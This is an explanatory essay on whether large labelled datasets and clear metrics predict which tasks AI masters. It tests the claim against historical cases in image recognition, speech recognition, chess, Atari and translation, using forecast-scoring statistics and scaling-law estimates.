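# Do large datasets and clear metrics predict what AI will master next? The track record

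## The claim and how to test it

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples or practice, without a programmer writing down the steps. People who forecast its progress often assume that AI will master a task soon after a large dataset and a clear measure of success exist for it. This rule is appealing mostly because forecasters can easily check for both in advance, for example by finding out whether a million captioned photographs exist, while they can't look up how close researchers are to a good idea.

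Spam filtering is an everyday example. Users of a large email service mark messages as junk millions of times, and those marks make up the dataset. Success is measured by how often the filter sorts new messages correctly. In *What can machine learning do?*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) argue that such filters stay good even though spammers keep changing their tricks, because new emails arrive faster than spam changes and so the examples never go badly out of date.

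The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning, including large digital datasets of inputs paired with outputs, and clear feedback with definable goals and metrics. Most of the others narrow the field further, for example by requiring that the task tolerate errors and need no long chain of reasoning or physical dexterity. A forecaster who applied all eight would therefore predict fewer successes than one who looked only for data and a metric. The best-known version of the claim is older and blunter. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay published by the science website Edge at the start of 2016, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that datasets limit how fast AI advances more than algorithms do.

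### The basic terms

A labelled dataset pairs each input with the correct output, such as photographs with the names of what they show or medical records with the right diagnoses. Supervised learning trains a system on such a dataset. The system produces an output, and the training procedure compares it with the label and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that its next output on a similar input is closer to the correct one.

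Correct answers are hard to get in some fields, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell name psychiatric diagnosis, hiring and legal cases as examples. A firm may have records of a million job applications with a manager's decision on each, but a system trained on them learns to copy the managers, including their mistakes. Correct answers are easier to get for skin cancer, because a biopsy establishes whether a mole was cancerous. Programs trained on biopsy results can diagnose it more accurately than doctors.

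A metric is a number that measures how well a system does a task, computed the same way for everyone. A training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a metric as a statistic that you care about and an objective as a metric that the system tries to optimise. The two can differ even in a spam filter. Suppose the filter gives a message a 72% chance of being spam and sends everything above 50% to the junk folder. The email service cares about the share of messages that end up in the right folder, so on its metric a spam message scored at 51% counts the same as one scored at 99%. The usual training objective, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct answer. Here the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33, if the message was spam, and −ln 0.28, or about 1.27, if it was a letter from a friend.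 Log loss therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily. A filter that improves on this objective will generally improve on the metric too, but for many jobs nobody can write down an objective that matches what people want so closely.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns without answers to copy. It tries something, receives a number (the reward) for how well it went, and adjusts to get a higher reward next time. It often practises in a simulator, a program that reproduces a task's rules or physics so that the system can generate its own data. In self-play, a system practises a game against copies of itself. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell treat chess and Go as exceptions to their warning about long chains of reasoning because a computer can simulate both games quickly and perfectly, and so generate millions of correctly labelled examples without anyone labelling them. They add that most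 real tasks have no such simulator.

A verifier is an automatic procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right. A test suite does this for software by running the program on inputs with known results, and a proof checker does it for mathematics. A verifier can supply the reward in reinforcement learning without any record of how anyone solved the problem before.

Transfer is when a system gains ability at one task by training on another. For example, a system trained only to predict the next word of web pages can learn to translate. Transfer complicates the rule because it means AI can master a task that has no dataset of its own.

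### Three versions of the rule

People who cite the rule mean different things by it, and a single case can refute one version while confirming another.

The labelled-data version of the claim depends on a large labelled dataset for the task itself. In the looser generated-data version, a measurable objective is enough if the system can produce its own data. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came close to this second version in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024). He said a problem suits AI if it has an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise against, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

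The checking version, the most recent, predicts progress on tasks whose answers can be checked easily and automatically. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, made this into a "law" of AI training, and Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, called ease of checking the most predictive feature of a task. Yoshua Bengio and Carina Prunkl offer some support in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, where they report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have brought the largest gains on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify.

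In chess, the generated-data and checking versions of the claim coincide, because the rules let a system generate practice games and determine the result. They differ in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a finished proof but helps only a system that already gets some proofs right, because a system that never does earns no reward. That initial ability has to come from elsewhere, usually from transfer.

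A program that mastered Go without human games would be evidence against the labelled-data version of the claim and for the generated-data version. A program that used old hiring records to pick good employees would be nearly the opposite evidence, because the records are a huge labelled dataset but there is no easy way to check who would have done the job well.

Using the word "data" loosely hides these differences. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, the researcher Jack Morris credits four breakthroughs to four new sources of data: ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), the text of the web, human judgements of what good text is, and verifiers such as calculators and compilers. This is a fair account of the history, but as a forecasting rule it is almost impossible to refute, because every learning system learns from something and it is hard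 to say what a definition of "dataset" that includes compilers would exclude.

### What counts as arrival

"Masters" also needs a definition. A system can master a task at three levels, each with its own date. At test level, it matches people on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a metric. At expert level, it matches professionals on the real task. At the level of routine use, people rely on it in ordinary work. An AI for tax returns could match accountants on a published set of specimen returns years before it could handle a real client's disorganized receipts, and a firm might take longer still to let it file anything. Routine use can also come before expert level. Facebook made more than 4.5 billion machine translations a day in 2017, according to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, at a quality well short of a professional translator's.

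Routine use depends partly on money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the economy as a line of tasks *i* running from 0 to 1 and defines two shares of it:

$$m_A = \int_0^1 \mathbb{I}[c_A(i) < w]\,di \qquad\qquad m_H = \int_0^1 \mathbb{I}[c_H(i) < B]\,di$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each integral gives the share of tasks that meet its condition. In the first, $c_A(i)$ is the cost of having an AI agent do the task, which is low only where the task's environment and reward are cheap to measure, and $w$ is the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. In the second, $c_H(i)$ is the cost for a human expert to check the result in reasonable time, and $B$ is the most anyone will pay for that check. When a task meets the first condition but not the second, the AI costs less than a person, but checking its work costs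 more than anyone will pay, so a careful firm will hold back from using it.

The test is to establish, for each domain, what labelled dataset and metric existed at the start of 2016, and whether and when AI had reached test level, expert level and routine use by December 2026. Fixing the first date matters because Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criterion covers datasets that exist "or can be created", and once AI has mastered something it is always easy to argue that somebody could have created the dataset. The window of almost eleven years gives the rule a fair test, since Wissner-Gross put the average lag between dataset and breakthrough at under three years.

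Some famous successes don't count as predictions because they came before the 2016 essay. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on the ImageNet test, compared with 5.1% for a person. The test has 1,000 kinds of object and counts an answer as wrong only if the right label is missing from the system's five best guesses. Image recognition had therefore reached test level almost a year before the essay, though expert level and routine use remained open. He and colleagues noted that their system still made mistakes that are easy for people to avoid.

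### Scoring the forecasts

Weather forecasters have long scored yes-or-no predictions, and NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, calls the four possible outcomes hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. In an invented example with 100 tasks, a forecaster predicts that AI will master every task that had a large dataset and a clear metric in 2016, and that it won't master the rest.

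| | AI arrived by 2026 | AI did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and metric in 2016 (forecast: yes) | 16 hits | 8 false alarms |
| One or both missing (forecast: no) | 4 misses | 72 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of actual arrivals that the forecaster predicted, or hits divided by hits plus misses. Here it is 16/20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-arrivals for which the forecaster wrongly said yes, which is 8/80, or 10%. A gap this wide between the two rates means the rule is useful.

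If the left-hand column stays the same but the right-hand one changes to 64 false alarms and 16 correct rejections, the hit rate is still 80%, but the false-alarm rate is now also 80%. AI mastered 16 of the 80 tasks with a dataset and metric and 4 of the 20 without, which is one in five in both groups. Knowing whether a task has a dataset and metric therefore doesn't help predict whether AI will master it. A list of successes, however long, contains only the left-hand column, so it cannot distinguish a good rule from a useless one.

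Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, and Geddes (1990) gives an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that the government tightly controlled labour in all of them, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since other factors might be masking a real effect. The East Asian sample was misleading,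 even though it looked more varied than the original five, because the whole region was growing fast. A list of well-known AI projects has the same defect, since projects mostly become well known by succeeding.

Counting the share of correct forecasts does not solve the problem. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for parts of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page on forecast scoring, gives the results: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct rejections. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. His false-alarm rate, the share of cases without a tornado in which he forecast one, was also misleadingly low, at 2.6% (72 of 2,752). Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* distinguishes this rate from the false-alarm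 ratio, the share of "yes" forecasts that were wrong. Finley's false-alarm ratio was 72%.

The distinction between the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio matters more for AI than for tornadoes, because nobody has a complete list of tasks. Adding 720 obscure tasks to the invented table, none with a dataset and none mastered, would cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% without improving the rule. The false-alarm ratio would stay at 8 out of 24. Testing the rule only on benchmarks creates the opposite problem. If AI ends up matching people on nearly all of them, a forecaster who always says "yes" will be right nearly every time. Benchmarks are also a skewed sample, since, as Wei points out, one that is hard to check struggles to become popular. The informative cases are tasks with plenty of data where AI stalled and tasks with no data that AI mastered anyway.

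A good score would not show that datasets cause progress. Researchers tend to build datasets for problems they already expect to solve, so a dataset may be a sign of coming progress as well as a cause of it. This hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a great deal to anyone who follows Wissner-Gross's suggestion and funds new datasets to speed up breakthroughs.

Predicting which tasks AI will master is also different from predicting when. CASP, a contest in which programs predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. By Hassabis's account, a program first predicted shapes to within the width of an atom in 2020, 26 years after the metric appeared and after a decade of little progress. For ImageNet, the wait from dataset to test level was about five years. Someone who applied the rule to proteins in 1994 would have been right that AI would master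 the task but badly wrong to expect it soon, while the same forecast made in 2016 would have been right about the timing too. The number of known protein structures had grown in between, reaching about 170,000 by the time AlphaFold 2 trained on them. But the rule doesn't specify how large a dataset must be, so the 2016 forecaster had no way of knowing that the wait was nearly over.

A forecast without a date can never be proven wrong, because its defenders can always say "not yet". The December 2026 deadline makes the claim testable, but it is somewhat unfair, because a task that counts as a false alarm now may be mastered in 2028.

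## The 2016 evidence that datasets come first

Wissner-Gross's 2016 essay bases its case for datasets on the dates of six famous AI advances. For each advance, it gives how many years earlier researchers first proposed the main algorithm and how many years earlier the main dataset became available.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
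| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese to English translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
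| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |
| **Average** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

The oldest dataset was six years old when its breakthrough came, and the youngest algorithm was ten. In the Edge essay, Wissner-Gross concluded that the algorithm behind a breakthrough has often been published years earlier, and that what was missing was a large, high-quality dataset. If so, building datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than work on algorithms alone.

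Six cases are not many, and several of them look different in the reports of the people who built or tested the systems.

### Checking the six rows

Speech recognition had not reached human level in 1994. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the best published machine results with people's on six collections of recorded speech. On one of them, the Switchboard collection of ordinary telephone conversations, human transcribers got about 4% of the words wrong. In 1994 a recogniser that was among the best at *Wall Street Journal* sentences got about 67% wrong, and a 1996 system got 43% wrong.

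The *Wall Street Journal* recordings are also the wrong dataset for spontaneous speech, because they contain people reading sentences aloud, which is much easier for a machine to recognise. In one experiment that Lippmann describes, people held conversations and later read out the transcripts. The machine error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings. Machines did worse than people even on the newspaper sentences. *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance* (van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken, 1995) reports an error rate of 12.6% for three recognisers and 2.6% for native listeners. Specialists knew about the gap. *Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique of two more optimistic papers, notes that even those papers put machines an order of magnitude behind people.

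The database of games played a supporting part in Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. When a position resembled ones that grandmasters had reached, the program gave a bonus to the moves they had favoured, which tilted its search toward those moves. The bonuses ran out as the game moved away from familiar positions. In one game Deep Blue came out of the opening with a comfortable position and played on without any bonuses. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, had already beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, three years before the essay's date for the database, by searching about 700,000 positions a second. The 1997 machine searched more than 100 million. Chip speed seems more likely than the database to have been the limiting factor.

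Google's translation row has a lag of zero because Google gathered the text in the same year. A forecaster in 2004 could not have predicted that dataset without knowing Google's plans. The row also lists only one of the two kinds of data a statistical translator needs. English web pages help it produce fluent English, but it also needs the same documents in both languages to learn which words correspond.

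Watson's lag is counted from 2010 because IBM refreshed its documents that year. Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues write in *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* that the team used an August 2010 snapshot of Wikipedia, with 3.5 million articles, as its baseline. If IBM had taken a fresh copy in January 2011, the lag would have been zero, even though Watson would have been no different.

The software held Watson back for most of the project. IBM began by adapting its existing question-answering system and trying it on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues. The documents it searched contained the answers to more than 90% of them, but it got only 13% right. After the team had rebuilt nearly everything, Watson correctly answered 59.0% of a larger set of unseen questions using Wikipedia as its source, Chu-Carroll and colleagues report. Expanding the text from 13 to 59 gigabytes added another 11.4 percentage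 points. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but better methods account for a much larger gain than better documents do.

The ImageNet row holds up best, because "near-human" is a fair description and ImageNet is a labelled dataset in the full sense. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the report on the contest, gives GoogLeNet an error rate of 6.8%, against 5.1% for one well-practised person on the same images. A second person did much worse, with an error rate of 12.0% against GoogLeNet's 5.8% on 258 images.

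The Arcade Learning Environment is a simulator with no recorded games or labels. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, describe software built on an emulator, a program that reproduces the Atari 2600 console on a modern computer. The software passes the screen to a learning program, accepts joystick moves, and tracks the score and when the game ends. It can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, so the learner produces its own data by playing. The Atari achievement was real, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes a scale on which random play scored 0% and a professional games tester 100%. But the achievement supports the generated-data version of the rule and has little to do with labelled data.

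Of the six rows, one lists an advance that had not happened, one gives too much credit to a minor ingredient, and one counts a simulator as a dataset.

### Where the clock starts

Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm from its first proposal, but most datasets from the version the winning system used. This almost automatically makes datasets look newer than algorithms. An algorithm is first published only once, while people update a document collection every year or so, so the latest version will be recent whether or not it mattered.

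Even if the 1994 advance in the speech row was real, the lag depends on which dataset is counted. Lippmann calls Resource Management, a 1988 collection of sentences for querying a naval database, the first large-vocabulary collection in wide use for recognising continuous speech from unfamiliar talkers. Counting from that collection makes the lag six years instead of three, and counting from a 1984 collection of spoken digits makes it ten, the same as the age of the algorithm.

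The gaps in other rows also depend on the start date chosen. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) dates ImageNet to 2009 and its annual contest to 2010, so the essay's four-year gap could be five. IBM already had documents containing most of the *Jeopardy!* answers in 2007. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) dates Stella, the emulator on which the Arcade Learning Environment is built, to 1996. The next table keeps the start dates for chess and translation and changes the other four.

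| Advance | Essay's lag (years) | Lag from first usable version (years) | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1994 | 3 | 6 | Resource Management, 1988 |
| Chess, 1997 | 6 | 6 | Unchanged |
| Translation, 2005 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Watson, 2011 | 1 | 4 | IBM's first document collection, 2007 |
| Images, 2014 | 4 | 5 | ImageNet, 2009 |
| Atari, 2015 | 2 | 19 | Stella emulator, 1996 |
| **Average** | **2.7** | **6.7** | |

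Datasets are still younger than algorithms, with an average age of 6.7 years against 18.2, but the ratio of algorithm age to dataset age falls from nearly seven to under three. Most of the change comes from Atari, where it is debatable whether an emulator without a convenient interface was "usable" by researchers. Without the Atari row, the new average age for datasets is 4.2 years.

A defender of the essay can reasonably argue that size and quality matter, so each dataset should be dated by the version that worked. Resource Management contains about four hours of speech, while the newspaper collection grew from 12 hours to 62. But the same argument applies to algorithms. GoogLeNet was a new design in 2014, not the convolutional network of 1989. DeepMind introduced its Atari program in 2013, and IBM settled on Watson's architecture in late 2007. Dated by the version that worked, these three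 algorithms were zero, two and four years old, an average of two years. The essay's dataset ages for the same three rows average 2.3 years, so the gap in these rows disappears when datasets and algorithms are dated the same way.

### Missing failures

All six advances are successes, and selecting only successes is the mistake Geddes described. Lippmann's paper contains a case that could have gone in the table as a failure. The 1984 digits collection has more than 25,000 recordings of people reading out digits, and the metric is simply the share of digit strings that the listener gets wrong. Ten years later the best machine got 0.72% wrong, while attentive people got 0.009% wrong. Switchboard, from 1992, is another example, since machines were still making ten times as many errors as people in 1996.

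The best defence is that Wissner-Gross was comparing two ingredients within each success, which doesn't require looking at failures. If datasets usually arrive last, they were probably what the field was waiting for, which would make a good dataset necessary for a breakthrough, or close to it. But the forecasting rule is a stronger claim, that a breakthrough usually follows once the dataset exists, and testing it does require looking at failures.

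### Missing computing power

Wissner-Gross mentions hardware only in passing, as something that researchers optimise old algorithms for. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to measure how much each ingredient contributed to progress on ImageNet. They started from a collection of 124 image-recognition models, extended it, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy *P*, the share of images for which its first guess is right. Leaving out the error term, it is:

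$$P = s(C)\,s(D), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year}-2012) + 0.154\,\ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(\text{year}-2012) + 0.063\,\ln(\text{data})$$

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and data is the number of training images. Both are expressed as multiples of the amounts used for AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. The year is a proxy for better algorithms. Because the formula multiplies two fractions, more data can't fully make up for too little compute, or vice versa.

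For AlexNet, the formula gives an accuracy of 61%. Ten times the compute raises this to 66%, and ten times the data raises it to 62%. Five years of better algorithms, with compute and data held fixed, raise it to 73%. Nearly all of the gain from better algorithms comes through *C*, because newer algorithms made better use of compute. Their estimated improvement in using data is too small to distinguish from zero.

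*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) divides the credit for progress between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a much later model trained on more images, among algorithms, compute and data. Each ingredient's share depends on which one is changed first, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six possible orders, a method called the Shapley value. Algorithms get 43.7% of the credit, compute 44.4% and data 11.9%. The paper's summary rounds the overall split to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

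Erdil and Besiroglu's result is weaker evidence against the essay than it looks, because their method measures only the value of adding data to a model that already had 1.2 million labelled images. AlexNet and ResNet-50 used the same number of images, so the method gives data no credit for the progress between them and gives algorithms 64.9%. That doesn't mean ResNet-50 could have learned without ImageNet. The researchers also had too few models to estimate the data terms well, and had to add assumptions to keep the estimates realistic.

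The split weakens the rule's predictions about timing. *Introduction to Computer Vision* reports that the contest's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. Every team trained on the same data throughout, so the dataset can't explain why success came in the mid-2010s and not in 2010 or 2020. Similarly, a study that Erdil and Besiroglu cite found hardware about twice as important as software in the historical progress of chess programs.

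### Datasets that follow progress

In two of the six rows, researchers built datasets or simulators for problems they already expected to solve. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that good play across the Atari games was a goal "attainable in a short time-frame", though one that would take new breakthroughs. The two-year lag therefore partly reflects their judgement that the goal was within reach. Speech research followed a similar pattern. The error rate on Resource Management fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years, and the field then moved on to harder newspaper sentences because the old collection had become too easy.

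Data can also pile up without anyone planning it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build an economic model in which data is a by-product of ordinary work. The output of task *i* is:

$$y_i = \psi^L\, l + \psi^K_i\big(\mathcal{A}_i(\mathbf{D})\big)\, k$$

Here *l* is labour, *k* is capital (in this case, AI systems), and each *ψ* is the output per unit of the input beside it. The term $\mathcal{A}_i(\mathbf{D})$ is the data useful for task *i*, including data from other tasks. More useful data makes capital more productive, and firms automate a task when using capital becomes cheaper than using labour. Doing the task then generates more data, which improves the AI further.

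In this loop, a newly automated task may be rich in data because firms have been automating it. Whether the process eventually reaches every task depends on how easily tasks can replace one another (σ) and on the returns to extra data (η). Without data spillovers between tasks, the economy automates fully in the long run if σ is at most 1/η. If σ is higher, capital can concentrate in a few data-rich tasks while people do the rest indefinitely. But if every task can benefit from every other's data through some chain of related tasks, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η, so AI can eventually take over even a task with little data of its own. Full automation is slow, though, because in the version without growing capital the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time.

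Feedback of this kind weakens the essay's evidence more than its conclusion. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, data still causes automation and is the main bottleneck. They also find some support for something like Wissner-Gross's advice. When tasks depend heavily on each other, firms put too little capital into data-poor tasks because no firm counts the benefit its data brings to others. A planner would start by shifting capital towards those tasks, but would do the reverse when tasks are easy to substitute. The paper derives these results from theory, not from measured datasets.

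The people who built the Atari environment thought success was within reach, but they also helped cause it, because DeepMind's program needed an environment to play the games in.

### The essay's own forecasts

Wissner-Gross suggested that, given the right datasets, the algorithms and hardware of the time might already be enough for machines "in a few years" to write long creative works at a human level, complete standardised exams, and perhaps pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text conversation alone.

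The forecast about exams came true in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam and scored well on many school and university entrance tests. The Turing test forecast came true in 2025, in an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, and they picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, as the human 73% of the time. These results came seven and nine years after the essay, later than it had predicted. The forecast about creative writing is hard to score because, although there were millions of books to learn from, there is no agreed measure of a human-level novel.

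GPT-4 learned mostly from general text, not from a special collection of exams as in the essay. It also used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so the essay's claim that the algorithms might already exist looks wrong. The claim could be defended by calling the transformer a variant of the neural networks of the 1980s, just as GoogLeNet was a variant of a 1989 design, but by that standard almost any future system would count as an old algorithm with new data.

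## Learning from labelled examples: images, speech and translation

The labelled-data version of the rule is most likely to hold for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. At the start of 2016, each had a large set of human-made answers and a metric that most researchers accepted.

### How a system learns from examples

Suppose a program has to tell cats from dogs using two numbers for each photograph, one for how pointed the ears are and one for the length of the whiskers. The program multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the animal is a cat. If the numbers for one photograph are 2 and 1, and the weights start at 0.1 and −0.3, the total is −0.1 and the probability is 0.475.

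The label says that the animal is a cat, so the right probability was 1. With log loss as the training objective, each weight changes by this rule:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(p-y)\,x$$

Here *p* is the program's probability, *y* is the correct answer (1 for a cat, 0 for a dog), *x* is the input that the weight multiplies, and *η* is a small step size. With *η* at 0.1, the weights move to 0.205 and about −0.248, and the program now gives "cat" a probability of 0.54 for the same photograph. Training repeats this over many labelled photographs. Researchers then test the program on photographs they held back, because a program can memorise its examples without learning anything general.

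Real networks have millions of weights arranged in layers, and they start from the raw pixels, so nobody has to measure features such as ears. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Translation follows the same steps, with a foreign sentence plus the translation so far as the input and the next word a human translator wrote as the label.

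### How much data it takes to halve the error

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, came closest to supplying the dataset size that the rule leaves unspecified. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, spent roughly 50 years' worth of processor time training networks on ever larger slices of the same datasets. Over a wide range, the error followed a power law:

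$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

*m* is the number of training examples, *α* is a constant, and *β* is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. Halving the error takes *k* times as much data, where $k^{\beta} = 1/2$, so $k = 2^{1/|\beta|}$. If *β* is −0.2, *k* is $2^5$, or 32.

| Task | Exponent *β* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Images, first guess wrong | −0.309 | 9 times |
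| Images, all five guesses wrong | −0.488 | 4 times |
| Speech, wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| German to English, wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 225 times |

The translation system learned from 4.5 million sentence pairs, and halving its error would have taken about a billion. Better network designs lowered the whole curve of error against data but did not make it steeper.

The law has limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, the image networks did little better than chance, and with very large datasets, mislabelled examples and real ambiguity set a minimum error rate that more data cannot reduce. The useful amount of data also depends on the size of the model. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million weights kept improving until about 860. Beyond such a point,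 extra data helps only with a bigger model and more computing to train it.

Later work mostly supports the pattern. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) lists studies that found power laws in vision and language, and one that fitted a differently shaped curve when there were few examples. A forecaster can therefore run a small pilot, estimate *β* and extrapolate. This is more useful than asking whether a dataset is "large", but it only predicts a score, so someone still has to decide which score counts as mastering the task.

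### Images

ImageNet's pictures came from web searches, and paid online workers confirmed what each one showed. The full collection has about 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. The yearly contest used 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses per image. Its organisers changed the categories and training images in 2011 and 2012, then kept the same roughly 1.28 million training images.

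| Year | Winning error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

The large drop in 2012 came from AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on two graphics cards. Other teams soon switched to the same approach.

From 2012 to 2017, the winning error in the ImageNet competition fell about sevenfold while the training images stayed the same. At the exponent Hestness and colleagues measured for how error falls as data grows, the same fall from data alone would have taken about 56 times as many images, or some 70 million. The estimate is crude because they measured the exponent on a newer network design than AlexNet and on at most 800 images of each kind of object.

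High accuracy on the contest's images did not guarantee the same accuracy on others. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley followed ImageNet's original procedure to build a new test set, and existing systems were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. The systems that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, so the progress was real, but their comfortable margin over people applied only to the original images.

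### Speech

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate. They line up the machine's transcript with a careful human one, count the words the machine replaced, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words spoken.

Machines did badly in the 1990s on Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations between strangers on set topics, totalling some 260 hours. Fisher, a second collection of calls, raised the total to about 2,000 hours in the mid-2000s, but the extra data did not solve telephone speech recognition. In 2011 Microsoft researchers cut the error on one telephone test from 27.4% to 18.5% by replacing part of the recogniser with a deep neural network, using the same 309 hours of training speech.

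Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its speech recognition system had reached human parity. Its researchers had sent a standard set of test calls to a professional transcription service, whose transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had a very slightly lower error rate on both.

IBM disputed the human figure. It had several transcribers work on each call and a senior colleague check the result, and in March 2017 it reported human error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, a set of calls between relatives. IBM's own system scored 5.5% and 10.3%. Microsoft matched the 5.1% figure that August, reaching human parity on Switchboard by the stricter standard, but the gap on CallHome was still wide. IBM also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard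 test appeared in the training data, which made the test easier for machines.

The result carried over better to some speakers than to others. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans, and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The companies' systems had improved since the 1990s, but the benchmark's few dozen callers, chatting on assigned topics, were a poor sample of the people who would use them.

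Automatic transcripts of real recordings still contained errors in 2025. The organisers of that year's translation contest transcribed YouTube clips with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and found that it sometimes invented text. The clips were the hardest material in the contest to translate, probably because of errors in the transcripts. The organisers used a 2023 version of Whisper, so newer systems may do better.

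### Translation and the trouble with its metric

A parallel corpus is a collection of texts paired with their translations. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers built the first successful statistical translation systems from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. The European Parliament and the United Nations later supplied much more parallel text.

The usual metric, BLEU, dates from 2002 and also came from IBM. It measures how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the machine's translation also occur in a human one:

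$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Each $p_n$ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the machine translation that appear in the human translation, *r* is the length of the human translation and *c* is the length of the machine translation. The first factor penalises translations that are too short.

BLEU scores a machine translation using the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in a human translation. If the human translation is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote", the machine translation "The minister stepped down on Monday after the vote" has exactly the right meaning. Its four shares are 7/9, 5/8, 3/7 and 2/6, and its BLEU score is 0.51. "The minister resigned on Tuesday after the vote" gets the day wrong and scores 0.50. Such scoring errors partly cancel out when averaged over thousands of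 sentences, and BLEU was good enough to guide research while machine translations were mostly bad, but it became less useful as they improved.

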